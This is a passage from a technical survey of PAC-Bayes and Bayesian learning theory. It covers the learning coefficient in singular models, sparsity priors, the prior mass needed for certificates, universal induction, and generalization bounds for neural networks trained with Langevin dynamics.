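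The proof uses Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities, which provides changes of variables that turn the excess risk into a product of even powers, up to a positive factor. Suppose a new variable u appears as u^(2i) in the excess risk and as u^j in the volume element. Keeping u^(2i) below ε restricts u to at most ε^(1/(2i)), and the integral of u^j up to that point is proportional to ε^((j+1)/(2i)). The smallest exponent of ε over all variables and all changes of variables is λ, and m is the largest number of variables that have this exponent in a single change of variables.

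The function a²b² is already a product, and both variables give 1/2, so the multiplicity is 2. For a² + b², we can substitute a = u and b = uv, which algebraic geometers call a blow-up. The excess risk becomes u²(1 + v²), and the area element da db becomes u du dv. With i = 1 and j = 1, the exponent is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Wang and Yang apply a blow-up to the three-parameter function (x² + y²)z². The pair x, y gives 1 and z gives 1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1.

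If an optimum lies inside the parameter region and the prior density is positive there, λ is at most d/2. λ can be larger when the optimum is on the boundary, as it is for a coin that always lands heads. That model has one parameter, so d/2 = 1/2, but the earlier calculation gave a prior mass proportional to ε, so λ = 1.

### Watanabe's expansion of the marginal likelihood

The volume law leads to a general version of the BIC formula. Under logarithmic loss with η = 1,

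−ln Z = L(h*) + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + a remainder that stays bounded in probability.

To see where the terms come from, replace L(h) − L(h*) by its expected value nΔ(h). The integral that remains is

∫ exp(−nΔ) dπ = ∫ n exp(−nε) π(A_ε) dε.

The right-hand side is the average prior mass when the tolerance ε has an exponential distribution with mean 1/n. By the volume law, it is of order n^(−λ)(ln n)^(m−1). For a²b² and n = 10,000, the negative logarithm of the integral is 3.0, close to the 2.9 for the prior mass at ε = 0.0001. The BIC penalty for the two parameters would be ln n ≈ 9.2, so BIC would understate the marginal likelihood by a factor of about 500, apart from sampling variation.

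The hard part of Watanabe's proof is replacing the sample loss by its expectation, which requires the Bernstein condition for logarithmic loss. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, note that the condition holds automatically if the model contains the true distribution, but consider it unclear how reasonable the assumption is for real data.

The threshold also determines the prediction error when the model contains the truth. Under logarithmic loss, the expected regret against the truth is the sum of the expected errors over all rounds, so a total of λ ln n suggests an error of about λ/n in round n. Levine states the corresponding theorem that the expected KL divergence of the averaged distribution from the truth is λ/n plus smaller terms.

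For model selection, *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024) describes a singular BIC that replaces d/2 with an estimate of λ. λ is hard to estimate because it depends on the unknown true distribution as well as the model.

### A finite-sample bound

Watanabe's expansion describes a fixed model as n grows and does not limit the remainder at any given n. Wang and Yang derive a finite-sample bound that also applies to losses other than the logarithmic one. They assume that constants K and t₀ exist such that

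E[exp(t(ℓ(h) − ℓ(h*) − Δ(h)))] ≤ exp(t²KΔ(h)/2)

for every h and every t between −t₀ and t₀. Like the Bernstein condition, this makes the fluctuations of the excess loss small for good hypotheses, but it also allows unbounded losses. For squared loss it holds with K = 32B² + 4σ² if all predictions lie between −B and B, the class contains the true regression function, and the noise is sub-Gaussian with variance parameter σ². For logistic loss, Wang and Yang verify it near the optimum, provided that neither class is almost certain for any input.

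For any η below both 2/K and t₀, their main theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

ρ_η[Δ] ≤ 2/((1 − ηK/2)ηn) × [−ln ∫ exp(−(1 + ηK/2)ηnΔ/2) dπ + ln(2/δ)].

The proof changes measure twice. The first step bounds the risk under the Gibbs posterior by the training error and KL divergence of any fixed ρ, and the second bounds the training error of ρ by its true risk. A suitable choice of ρ then combines risk and divergence into the integral. Because the integral contains the true excess risk, the volume law applies to it directly, and the square brackets become

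λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + ln(2/δ) + C,

where C does not depend on n. As in Alquier's fast-rate bound, the temperature can stay constant as n grows.

In the example with prediction abx, let the noise variance be 1. Then B = 1 and K = 36, and setting η = 1/36 makes the factor outside the brackets equal to 144/n. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the integral contributes 1.5 and the confidence term 3.7, so the bound is 0.075. This is not much below 0.111, the average excess risk under the prior. With a million examples, the bound is 0.0010.

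### Low-rank matrices and ReLU networks

Wang and Yang apply the theorem to matrix completion. The learner sees noisy values of randomly chosen entries of a d₁ × d₂ matrix of rank q, and models the matrix as a product UV whose inner dimension k exceeds q. If d₁ is larger than d₂ by at least k − q,

2λ = q(d₁ + d₂ − q) + (k − q)(d₂ − q).

The first term is the number of free parameters in a matrix of rank q. The second comes from the k − q surplus columns of U and rows of V, whose product must be zero. Since V is the smaller factor, fixing its surplus rows at zero and leaving the surplus columns of U free loses the least prior mass. When d₁ and d₂ are closer together, a mixture of zeros in both factors loses less, and λ is lower than this formula gives.

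The printed formula for one of these cases, where k + d₁ + d₂ + q is odd, is too small by 1/4. The derivation in the appendix gives the right value. We can check this with a²b², the case of a 1 × 1 matrix with true value 0, where λ is 1/2 but the printed formula gives 1/4.

The second application is to networks of ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. Wang and Yang use a result of Nagayasu and Watanabe to show that λ is at most half the number of parameters in the smallest network that computes the true function, however large the fitted network is. A hidden unit with a sufficiently negative bias outputs zero for every input in a bounded range. Small changes in its parameters then have no effect, so surplus units need not raise the exponent.

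| Model | Half the number of parameters | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Product ab, true value 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 100 × 100 matrix, true rank 2, fitted rank 10 | 1,000 | 582 |
| 1000 × 100 matrix, true rank 2, fitted rank 10 | 5,500 | 1,490 |
| ReLU network with 10 inputs and 1,000 hidden units, true function needs 5 | 6,000.5 | at most 30.5 |

Bounds based on covering the parameter space depend on the total number of parameters. For the network with n = 10,000, their complexity term is 6,000.5 ln n ≈ 55,000, while the threshold gives at most 30.5 ln n ≈ 281. Wang and Yang conclude that their own bounds are substantially tighter, but they compare only these leading terms and report no experiments.

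### Priors for sparse coefficients

In singular models the dimension falls because different parameters give the same predictions. A prior can also lower it by favouring simple parameter vectors. Take a linear prediction with p coefficients, of which only s differ from zero in a good hypothesis. A sparsity prior can draw the number of non-zero coefficients first, then their positions, then their values. If all sets of s positions are equally likely, the right one adds

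ln C(p, s) ≤ s ln(p/s) + s

to the logarithm of the inverse mass. For p = 100,000 and s = 10, this is 100. With n = 10,000, the ten values add about (s/2) ln n ≈ 46, and the draw of s adds a little more. The total is far below (p/2) ln n ≈ 460,000.

Averaging over all sets of ten positions would involve about 10⁴³ of them. Dalalyan and Tsybakov avoid the enumeration with a continuous prior, which gives each coefficient c independently the density

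3/(2τ(1 + |c|/τ)⁴).

With a small scale τ, most coefficients are close to zero, but the tails fall slowly enough to allow a few large ones. To bound the divergence, the proof shifts the prior so that its centre is at a good coefficient vector. Shifting one coordinate by c multiplies its density by at most (1 + |c|/τ)⁴, so

KL(ρ‖π) ≤ 4 Σ ln(1 + |c_j|/τ).

Zero coefficients require no shift and add nothing to the divergence. Suppose the inputs have mean square 1, the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², and T = 4σ². With τ = σ/√(np), the spread of ρ around the good vector adds σ²/n to the error. If the ten non-zero coefficients each have size σ, each adds 41 to the divergence, and the bound on the expected squared error is 0.17σ². A Laplace prior with the same scale has lighter tails, so each non-zero coefficient would add about 31,600 to the divergence.

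The result holds even if the inputs are strongly correlated. Comparable bounds for the Lasso, which penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, require restrictions on the correlations. Dalalyan and Tsybakov consider their estimator computable for moderately large p.

### What the prior changes and what it leaves alone

If the prior density is continuous and positive at the optimal parameters, its shape affects only the constant in the volume law. Spreading a uniform prior over ten times the range in each of d parameters reduces the density by a factor of 10^d. In a regular model, this adds d ln 10 to the logarithm of the inverse mass at every small tolerance, or about 2,303 for 1,000 parameters, but does not change λ.

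A prior that vanishes at the optimal parameters can change λ itself. In the a²b² example, replacing the uniform density with 4ab, which is zero on both axes, makes a² and b² independent and uniform, so the near-optimal mass is ε(1 + ln(1/ε)). The exponent rises from 1/2 to 1, and at ε = 0.0001 the logarithm of the inverse mass rises from 2.9 to 6.9. The Jeffreys prior has the same effect in singular models. According to *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, it is zero at singularities and makes λ at least d/2. For the coin that always lands heads, however, the Jeffreys prior lowers the exponent from 1 to 1/2.

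Sparsity priors of the first kind lower λ by giving positive probability to sets of lower dimension. With p linearly independent inputs and a continuous positive prior density, λ is p/2. If the prior gives positive probability to the set of vectors with non-zero coefficients in exactly the right s positions, λ is s/2.

λ also depends on the model, the loss and the source of the data. In the ReLU example, a true function that needed 500 hidden units would raise the upper limit on λ from 30.5 to about 3,000. Lau and colleagues prove that reparameterising the model does not change λ if the change of variables is smooth and has a smooth inverse. The volume at a fixed tolerance does change, however, so a uniform prior on the new parameters can give a different bound at a given n.

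### Why the limiting exponent can mislead

A sample of n examples sets a tolerance ε of order 1/n, and the limit as ε tends to zero may not describe the prior mass well at that tolerance. We can measure the exponent at a given tolerance by how fast ln(1/π(A_ε)) grows with ln(1/ε). For a²b², it is 0.35 at ε = 0.01 and 0.41 at ε = 0.0001, and it approaches 1/2 slowly because of the logarithmic factor. The quantity Catoni used to define dimension, b times a weighted average of the excess risk, is also 0.41 at b = 10,000.

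Conversely, a regular model can look singular until the sample is very large. If the excess risk is a² + 10⁻⁶b², the parameter b changes it by at most one millionth. At ε = 0.0001, almost every b is acceptable and the near-optimal area is about √ε = 0.01, as if a were the only parameter. The limiting exponent is 1, but it matters only once n exceeds about a million.

The continuous prior of Dalalyan and Tsybakov works the same way. It gives probability zero to vectors with exact zeros. For fixed inputs and a fixed scale, its limiting exponent is therefore half the number of linearly independent inputs, which may be as high as 5,000 in the example. But typical draws for the coefficients that should be zero add only about pτ² = σ²/n to the error, so at the tolerance that n observations can resolve, the prior behaves almost as if those coefficients were exactly zero.

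Constants can matter as much as exponents. Suppose that in the ReLU example the prior makes each hidden unit inactive independently with probability 1/4. Requiring all 995 surplus units to be inactive then adds 995 ln 4 ≈ 1,379 to the logarithm of the inverse mass, almost five times the 281 from the threshold. Other settings of the surplus units may also predict well, so their true contribution could be smaller. The constant in the theorem for networks is unspecified.

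For matrix completion, Wang and Yang give an explicit constant. In the 1000 × 100 example, one term in it is about 12.7 million, while λ ln n is only about 21,000 for a million observations. With B = σ = 1 and η = 1/36, that term alone keeps the bound above 4, the largest possible squared error per entry, until n reaches about 460 million, although the matrix has only 100,000 entries. The constant comes from crude estimates of the integral, so the first form of the theorem could give a much smaller bound with a more accurate value of the integral at the given n.

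## Must the prior favour good hypotheses?

The guarantees so far improve when the prior gives more mass to good hypotheses. Such mass is sufficient for a good guarantee, but a learner might also succeed without it. Most PAC-Bayes bounds can give a low certificate only if the prior puts enough mass on hypotheses with low training error. Whether a learner also needs that mass to succeed depends on what the competing hypotheses predict.

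### What a low certificate requires

Picard-Weibel and colleagues study bounds that depend only on the average training error ρ[r] and the prior average of D(dρ/dπ), where D is a convex function, and that do not fall when either quantity rises. With D(t) = t ln t, the second quantity is the KL divergence, so the family includes Catoni's bound, the Seeger–Maurer bound and most others in the literature. For every bound in the family, the lowest certificate any ρ can attain depends only on how the training error is distributed under the prior.

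To prove this, take any ρ and group the hypotheses by training error. Within each group, replace the density of ρ relative to π by its average over the group. Each group keeps its total weight, so ρ[r] stays the same, and by Jensen's inequality the average of D does not increase. We can therefore find the best ρ by searching only over distributions of a single number, the training error. A network with ten million parameters and a pair of simple rules have the same best certificate if their training errors have the same distribution under their priors. Picard-Weibel and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why the divergence did not grow with network size in published experiments.

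They also prove that shifting prior mass towards lower training errors never raises the best certificate. A target certificate G therefore implies a minimum prior mass on good hypotheses. For Catoni's bound, we can set its minimum to at most G and rearrange:

∫ exp(−ηL) dπ ≥ exp(−ηnG + η²n/8)/δ ≥ exp(−2nG²)/δ.

The last step uses the most favourable η, 4G. Hypotheses with a training error well above G add almost nothing to the integral, so nearly all of it has to come from prior mass on hypotheses with lower error.

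Picard-Weibel and colleagues apply this to MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. Certifying an error of 1.5% with δ = 0.035 requires a prior that puts a mass of more than 5.3 × 10⁻¹² on predictors with a training error below 1.65%. Their numerical calculation suggests a stricter condition, a mass of 5.3 × 10⁻¹¹ on predictors with a training error below 1%.

Uninformed priors can easily fall short of even these small masses. A predictor that guesses every label at random has a probability below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ of reaching 1.65% error. If the prior already sorts the images perfectly into the ten digits and only assigns the names at random, the correct naming has probability 1/10!, or 2.8 × 10⁻⁷, which is enough. If it instead sorts the images into 20 equal clusters, two per digit, and labels each cluster at random, a single wrong label adds 5 percentage points to the error,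 so all 20 must be right. The probability of this is 10⁻²⁰ (Picard-Weibel and colleagues give an upper bound of 1.9 × 10⁻²⁰), far below the required mass.

That conclusion depends heavily on using Catoni's bound, which is loose at low training error. The table compares Catoni's bound, at its best η, with the Seeger–Maurer bound for the same priors.

| Prior | Mass on perfect labellings | Certificate, Catoni | Certificate, Seeger–Maurer |
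|---|---|---|---|
| Ten correct classes, random names | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.2% | 0.04% |
| 20 clusters, random labels | 10⁻²⁰ | 2.0% | 0.09% |
| 100 clusters, random labels | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 4.4% | 0.40% |

With the Seeger–Maurer bound, a mass of about 10⁻³⁹⁰ on predictors without training errors is enough to certify an error rate of at most 1.5%. Picard-Weibel and colleagues acknowledge that tighter bounds would require less mass, but they do not calculate how much. Their general theorem covers the Seeger–Maurer bound, so the certificate still depends only on training errors under the prior.

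The theorem does not cover some bounds because they use more than the average training error. Picard-Weibel and colleagues name the PAC-Bayes versions of Bernstein's inequality by Tolstikhin and Seldin and by Mhammedi, Grünwald and Guedj. They also name a bound by Jang and colleagues based on betting on coin tosses.

### Certificates and test sets

Researchers who certify neural networks often split the sample and centre the prior on a network trained on the first part. But they could also use the rest as an ordinary test set for that network. Picard-Weibel and colleagues compared the PAC-Bayes certificate with the test-set bound for 14 results published by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, and the test-set bound was lower in 13. For a convolutional network on MNIST, the certificate was 1.55% and the test-set bound was 1.20%. For a 15-layer network on the CIFAR image set, with half of the data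 used for the prior, they were 19.5% and 17.4%.

The exception was the Electricity data set, with 22.3% against 22.9%. A PAC-Bayes bound adds a divergence to the allowance for an unlucky sample, so it can beat the test-set bound only if the posterior has a lower error on the remaining data than the network at the centre of the prior. Picard-Weibel and colleagues argue that in the other cases the prior's small variance kept the posterior close to the prior. Most of the learning in those cases took place before the PAC-Bayes step, and the certificate confirmed that the first network generalised but did not explain why.

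### A learner that succeeds with a useless bound

Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct answer is yes for inputs above an unknown cut-off. The prior on the cut-off is uniform, but all the inputs lie in an interval of width 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ around the true cut-off, half on each side. After 1000 examples, the learner draws a cut-off from the prior restricted to cut-offs that make no training errors.

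These cut-offs have a prior mass below 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so even the Seeger–Maurer certificate is about 0.90 at δ = 0.05. However, the expected error is at most 2/1001 ≈ 0.002, by an argument that does not use the prior mass. If one of 1001 examples is left out, the other 1000 determine its answer unless it is the nearest example to the true cut-off on its side. At most two of the 1001 examples can therefore cause a mistake when left out, and the bound follows by exchangeability.

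A different fixed prior would not solve the problem in general. The unit interval contains 10¹⁰⁰⁰ intervals of this width, so every prior gives at least one of them a mass of at most 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

The learner succeeds because the data eliminate almost the whole prior and the remaining cut-offs agree on nearly all new inputs. At a finite learning rate, however, the small prior mass on good cut-offs leads to errors. With η = 1, cut-offs outside the narrow interval make about 500 mistakes in 1000 examples, so their weight falls by a factor of about 10²¹⁷. They still far outweigh the good ones, and a randomly drawn cut-off is wrong half the time. It takes about 4,600 examples before the good cut-offs have most of the weight.

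A prior that depends on the inputs can also give a good bound. A cut-off can split 2000 distinct inputs in only 2001 ways, so a uniform prior on these splits contributes at most ln 2001 ≈ 7.6. *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* (2021) makes this rigorous by pairing each training example with an imaginary second one. The prior may depend on the pairs but not on which member of each pair is the training example. The resulting bounds cover all classes of finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension. For empirical risk minimisation, *A Tight Excess Risk Bound via a Unified PAC-Bayesian–Rademacher–Shtarkov–MDL Complexity* (2017) replaces the divergence from a prior with the smallest worst-case regret under logarithmic loss, which also gives optimal bounds for these classes.

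### When low prior mass does mean high regret

Under logarithmic loss, the regret bounds have a converse if the true distribution h* is drawn at random from the prior. *Mutual Information, Metric Entropy, and Risk in Estimation of Probability Distributions* (Haussler and Opper, 1996) studies the expected regret of the Bayes mixture against h*, averaged over such draws. This average equals the mutual information between h* and the n observations, which measures how much information the observations give about h*. No other method has a lower average. If a method gives the whole sample the distribution Q and the mixture gives it M, the method's average exceeds the mixture's by KL(M‖Q), which is never negative.

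Let H be the Hellinger distance between h and h*, and let Δ be the excess risk of h when h* is the truth. One version of Haussler and Opper's theorem then states that

−∫ ln [∫ (1 − H²/2)ⁿ dπ(h)] dπ(h*) ≤ average regret ≤ −∫ ln [∫ exp(−nΔ) dπ(h)] dπ(h*).

Each inner integral is a smoothed measure of the prior mass near h*. The right-hand integral mainly measures the mass of hypotheses with Δ up to about 1/n, and the left-hand integral that of hypotheses with H² up to about 2/n. So, on average, the logarithm of the inverse mass bounds the regret from below and above.

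The two limits can be close. For observations with variance 1, an unknown mean and a standard normal prior, the average regret after 10,000 observations is ½ ln 10,001 ≈ 4.61. The theorem gives a lower limit of 4.41 and an upper limit of 5.11. In regular models with d parameters, the limits differ by about 0.69d, while the regret after n observations grows like (d/2) ln n.

Haussler and Opper also prove a lower bound for individual truths h*. The mixture's expected regret against h* is at least −ln ∫ (1 − H²/2)ⁿ dπ − γ, except on a set of truths with prior probability at most exp(−γ), which is less than 0.7% for γ = 5.

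The half-empty step densities from the example of Barron and colleagues provide such an exception. Suppose the whole prior is uniform on the densities at level N = 100,000, each of which is zero on half of the interval, and the data are uniform. Every hypothesis has infinite excess risk, so a bound based on prior mass near the truth is infinite. But the hypotheses' errors cancel in the mixture, so its regret is only about 0.000025 in a typical sample of 1000 observations, all in different cells.

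### Posteriors that cannot contract faster

Averaging does not help if the posterior itself must concentrate around the truth. In the proof of the three-condition theorem, the denominator of Bayes' rule is at least exp(−(C + 2)nε_n²) on most samples, and the expected numerator for a set A is at most π(A). So if π(A) is below exp(−(C + 3)nε_n²), the posterior mass of A tends to zero, even when A is a small ball around the truth.

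Castillo used small-ball probabilities to prove lower limits on posterior contraction rates in *Lower bounds for posterior rates with Gaussian process priors* (2008). The concentration function, which gives the upper limit on the contraction rate, also governs the lower one. In regression with a Brownian motion prior and a true function that is zero everywhere, the prior mass within ζ of the truth is about exp(−1.23/ζ²), and the posterior contracts at the rate n^(−1/4). The posterior mass within a small enough multiple of n^(−1/4) tends to zero because the prior mass there is too low. For 10,000 observations, n^(−1/4) is 0.1, while a straight-line fit would have an error of order 0.01. The slow rate is therefore a property of this posterior rather than a weakness of the proof, and a learner with a different prior can do better.

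### Limits that apply to every learner

For large classes, some truths are hard for all methods, whether or not they use a prior. For any prior, the Bayes mixture has the lowest average regret, so that average is a lower bound on every method's worst-case regret. *About adaptive coding on countable alphabets* (2012) uses this argument to find the unavoidable extra length of universal codes.

Yang and Barron (1999), in *Information-Theoretic Determination of Minimax Rates of Convergence*, obtain similar limits for estimation error. They pick m hypotheses that are all more than s apart and draw the truth from these at random. If the data contain I nats of information about the draw, Fano's inequality states that any method guesses wrongly with probability at least

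1 − (I + ln 2)/ln m.

For any predictor, the information I is at most its largest expected regret against the m hypotheses. A uniform mixture over a cover of radius ε, measured in the square root of the KL divergence, has regret at most ln N(ε) + nε². Choosing ε_n to make the two terms equal gives I ≤ 2nε_n². If ln m is 4nε_n² + 2 ln 2, every method guesses the wrong hypothesis at least half of the time. An estimate within s/2 of the truth would identify the correct hypothesis, so for some hypothesis in the class, the error is at least s/2 with probability at least 1/2.

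For example, suppose that the covering number at radius ε and the largest possible m at separation ε both have logarithm 1/ε. With n = 1000, ε_n is 0.1 and ln m is about 41, so s is about 0.024. No method can guarantee an error below 0.012 with probability above one half. Yang and Barron show that the best worst-case rate is exactly of order ε_n if all densities in a large class lie between two positive constants. Their condition on the class excludes models with finitely many parameters.

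The prior does not appear in this result, but every prior gives some ball of radius ε a mass of at most about 1/N(2ε), by the earlier packing argument. So low prior mass and high error are both unavoidable at the hardest truths in a large class. This doesn't show that learning an easier truth, such as the cut-off in the example above, requires prior mass.

### Does generalisation require universal induction?

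A prior that favours no hypothesis can prevent learning altogether. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, September 2026) illustrates this with functions from {0, …, 18} to itself. A learner sees that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. There are 19¹⁶ functions that fit these values, and exactly one in 19 of them takes any given value at 0. Under a uniform prior on all functions, the posterior prediction for f(0) is therefore still uniform, which is an example of a No Free Lunch theorem.

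The regret bound is exact in this case. The true function has prior probability 19⁻¹⁹, so the bound is 19 ln 19 ≈ 56, and the learner loses ln 19 on each of the 19 values. This prior probability is far higher than the mass of the good cut-offs in the earlier example, but here the functions that fit the data give conflicting predictions for all other inputs.

A learner with past experience still needs a bias. Ebtekar and colleagues treat each earlier problem as one input and its whole solution as the answer, and the same counting argument applies. A learner with a uniform prior over sequences of problems learns nothing about the next problem from those it has solved.

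They argue that the standard measures of complexity do not supply the missing bias. We can start with a prior that favours simple yes-or-no rules and flip every rule's answers on a fixed, randomly chosen half of the inputs. If we transform the prior and posterior in the same way, the KL divergence between them does not change, so the PAC-Bayes bound on the gap between risk and training error does not change either. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension also stays the same. But a rule that was right on 98% of the examples is now right on about half.

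The relabelling changes the certificate but not the gap, because the certificate also contains the training error. After seeing the data, a learner can therefore tell which of the two priors suited the problem. It can also prepare for both by giving each prior half of the mass, which adds only ln 2 to the divergence. But the bound gives no reason to expect that one of them will suit the next problem.

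Ebtekar and colleagues propose Solomonoff's mixture, which favours short programs, but let the programs consult all the background information available to the learner. This might include existing software and the contents of the web. They prove that the mixture's regret against a rival predictor, under logarithmic loss, is at most the algorithmic mutual information between the rival's code and the data, up to a constant. This is the number of bits that the rival's code saves in describing the data when the background information is already available.

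The new limit can be much smaller than ln(1/π(h)). Suppose the rival's code contains an endless string of random bits unrelated to the data. The prior probability of that code is zero, so the usual bound is infinite, but the regret is small because the code contains little information about the data. A rival can outperform the learner by a large margin only if its code already contains information about the answers. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that a short program with access to the same background is unlikely to produce such code.

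The result guarantees that no accessible alternative will predict much better, but not that the predictions will be accurate, as its proponents acknowledge. The No Free Lunch theorem shows that learning needs some bias, but not that the bias must favour short programs. If a class of rules has finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a learner can do almost as well as the best rule in the class without preferring any of its members. The choice of class is then the bias, and if the class is poor, even its best rule will have a high error.

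Leike and Hutter also showed that, for sequences of any fixed length, a suitable programming language can give the universal prior almost any form. Ebtekar and colleagues respond by treating the languages people already use as part of the background information. No program can calculate this version of the mixture either, and the theorem fails for yes-or-no answers scored 0 or 1. An opponent who knows the mixture's answers can make them all wrong, while either a rule that always says yes or one that always says no is right at least half the time.

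## What do prior-mass bounds say about neural networks?

A large neural network can often reach zero training error even when the labels of its training images are coin flips. It then gets 50% of new randomly labelled images wrong, whereas the same network trained on the true labels may get only a few percent of new images wrong. Training error and the number of parameters are the same in both cases, so they cannot explain the difference.

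The prior mass of the networks that fit the data can differ between true and random labels. Let U be the set of networks that fit all n labels, and let π(U) be its prior mass. If the labels are coin flips, any given network fits them with probability 2^(−n), so π(U) averages 2^(−n) over all labellings, whatever the prior. With 8,000 examples, ln(1/π(U)) is therefore almost always about 5,545 or more, and the Seeger–Maurer certificate for a random draw from U is at least about 50%, which is right because no network can predict coin flips better than chance. A certificate of 5% at δ = 0.01 would require ln(1/π(U)) to be at most 400. If true labels lead to values that low, the bounds can explain why networks predict well, but nobody can calculate π(U) directly for a realistic network.

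### Certificates for trained networks

In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy published the first non-trivial PAC-Bayes certificates for networks with many more parameters than training examples. They used normal distributions over the weights as both prior and posterior, which gives the KL divergence a simple formula. Moving one weight's mean by m prior standard deviations, with the variance unchanged, adds m²/2 to the divergence. Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2026), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, call this work a milestone but note that such certificates apply to algorithms designed to optimise them.

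Another approach is to compress the trained network. With a prior based on description length, a network that takes k bits to describe has a divergence of k ln 2. If a network compressed to 10,000 bits makes no mistakes on 60,000 training images, its certificate at δ = 0.05 is about 11%. Compression cannot give a misleadingly low certificate for random labels, because a network that reproduces them must encode them. With ten classes, 60,000 random labels take about 199,000 bits, which gives a certificate of 90%, the error rate of guessing.

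In 2019, Zhou and colleagues applied compression bounds to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues published further bounds based on description length. Li and Xu object that such bounds use the prior probability of a single network rather than the larger mass of all networks that predict almost equally well.

### The divergence as an area

Maurer and colleagues start from the Gibbs posterior instead of a compressed network. They show that the posterior's divergence from the prior depends only on the average training errors at higher temperatures.

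Let ρ_s be the Gibbs posterior with learning rate s, and let Z_s = ∫ exp(−sL) dπ. Differentiating −ln Z_s with respect to s gives

∫ L exp(−sL) dπ / Z_s = ρ_s[L].

Since Z_0 = 1 and L = nr, integrating from 0 to η gives

−ln Z_η = n ∫ ρ_s[r] ds, for s from 0 to η.

The divergence of the Gibbs posterior from the prior is −ln Z_η − ηρ_η[L], so

KL(ρ_η‖π) = n ∫ (ρ_s[r] − ρ_η[r]) ds, for s from 0 to η.

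This is n times the area between the curve of average training error against learning rate and a horizontal line at the curve's final height. The curve never rises, because its slope is −n times the variance of the training error under ρ_s.

We can check the formula on the three hypotheses A, B and C from the beginning. Their average total loss is 4.60 at η = 0, 3.94 at η = 0.25 and 3.30 at η = 0.5. The area under the curve is 1.97. Subtracting the rectangle below the final height, 0.5 × 3.30 = 1.65, leaves 0.32, which matches the divergence found earlier.

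The formula is standard in statistical mechanics, and Maurer and colleagues acknowledge that Ujváry and colleagues had used part of it for a similar purpose in 2023. It explains how a certificate can distinguish between two networks with no training errors. With true labels, the average training error typically falls quickly as the temperature drops from infinity, so the area is small. Only a tiny share of the prior fits random labels, so the error falls slowly and the area is large. Good generalisation at a low temperature should therefore already be visible in the training errors at high temperatures.

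### Langevin training

Nobody can sample exactly from a Gibbs posterior over the weights of a large network, but an idealised training process called Langevin dynamics approaches it. The weights start at a random draw from the prior and move continuously in the direction that lowers the training loss, while random noise disturbs them, more strongly at higher temperatures. With a Gaussian prior, the weights also need a weak pull towards zero. The Gibbs posterior is then the stationary distribution, so if the weights are distributed according to it at one moment, they stay distributed that way.

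Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics*, prove a bound that holds at any time during training. Let q_t be the distribution of the weights at time t. Applying the same random process to two distributions cannot increase the KL divergence between them, and the process leaves ρ_η unchanged. Hence

KL(q_t‖ρ_η) ≤ KL(π‖ρ_η).

Harel and colleagues compare this with the second law of thermodynamics. The identity behind the variational formula expands both sides, and the unknown ln Z cancels:

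KL(q_t‖π) ≤ ηn(π[r] − q_t[r]).

The right-hand side is n times the area of a rectangle with width η and a height equal to the fall in average training loss since the start. If the average initial loss is at most C, the divergence is at most ηnC, and the average gap between risk and training error is at most

√((ηnC + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

with probability at least 1 − δ. The gap may refer to yes-or-no errors even if the training loss is a smooth substitute. The bound does not depend on the number of parameters, the training time or the size of the gradients, and the process need not have come close to the Gibbs posterior.

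The learning rate still has to be low. With C = 0.7, n = 8000 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.19 at η = 0.1 but 1.67 at η = 8, which is too large to be informative. Because C is about the same for true and random labels, so is the bound. It can therefore guarantee a small gap only when there is enough noise to prevent the network from fitting random labels. Harel and colleagues report non-trivial but loose bounds on small two-class versions of several image sets and on a parity problem. They point out that more noise may raise the training error, so a smaller gap need not mean better predictions.

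The area formula improves this result when training has had time to approach the Gibbs posterior. Let λ_t be KL(q_t‖ρ_η) divided by its initial value, KL(π‖ρ_η). Maurer and colleagues prove that

KL(q_t‖π) ≤ λ_t ηn π[r] + (1 − λ_t)(−ln Z_η).

At the start λ_t is 1, and the bound is the area of the full rectangle under the initial loss. As λ_t falls towards zero, the bound approaches the area under the curve. If a logarithmic Sobolev inequality holds, λ_t falls exponentially with time, but the decay can be very slow at low temperatures.

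### Experiments on image classification

To estimate the area, Maurer and colleagues trained networks with a discrete version of Langevin dynamics at eight temperatures, with learning rates from η = 1/16 to η = 8. They calculated gradients from small random batches, added noise at each step and stopped when a slow running average of the loss no longer fell. Most experiments used 8000 training examples, a Gaussian prior and a bounded loss. The value at η = 0 is the average loss under the prior. Summing rectangles whose heights are the losses at the left end of each interval overestimates the area under a falling curve, so this part of the calculation is conservative.

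The difference between the training process and the Gibbs posterior is harder to control. For a network with 392,500 parameters, the known guarantees would require steps of order 10^(−7) even under favourable assumptions, but the experiments used steps of 0.005 or 0.01. Maurer and colleagues therefore added a heuristic calibration. They trained the same network on random labels and found the smallest factor that, when multiplied by the estimated divergence, gave a certificate of at least 50% at every temperature. They then multiplied the estimate for the true labels by the same factor.

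The table gives the results with true labels. The MNIST task was to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and the CIFAR-10 task was to separate animals from vehicles. LeNet-5 and VGG-16 are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. The other networks are fully connected.

| Data and network | Calibration factor | Bound, η = 1/8 | Bound, η = 8 | Test error, η = 8 | Test error, ordinary gradient training |
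|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two hidden layers | 0.77 | 17.7% | 8.6% | 5.0% | 3.6% |
| MNIST, three hidden layers | 0.26 | 23.5% | 13.1% | 5.5% | 3.6% |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 0.08 | 8.9% | 3.8% | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-10, two hidden layers | 0.89 | 29.1% | 22.7% | 17.2% | 14.2% |
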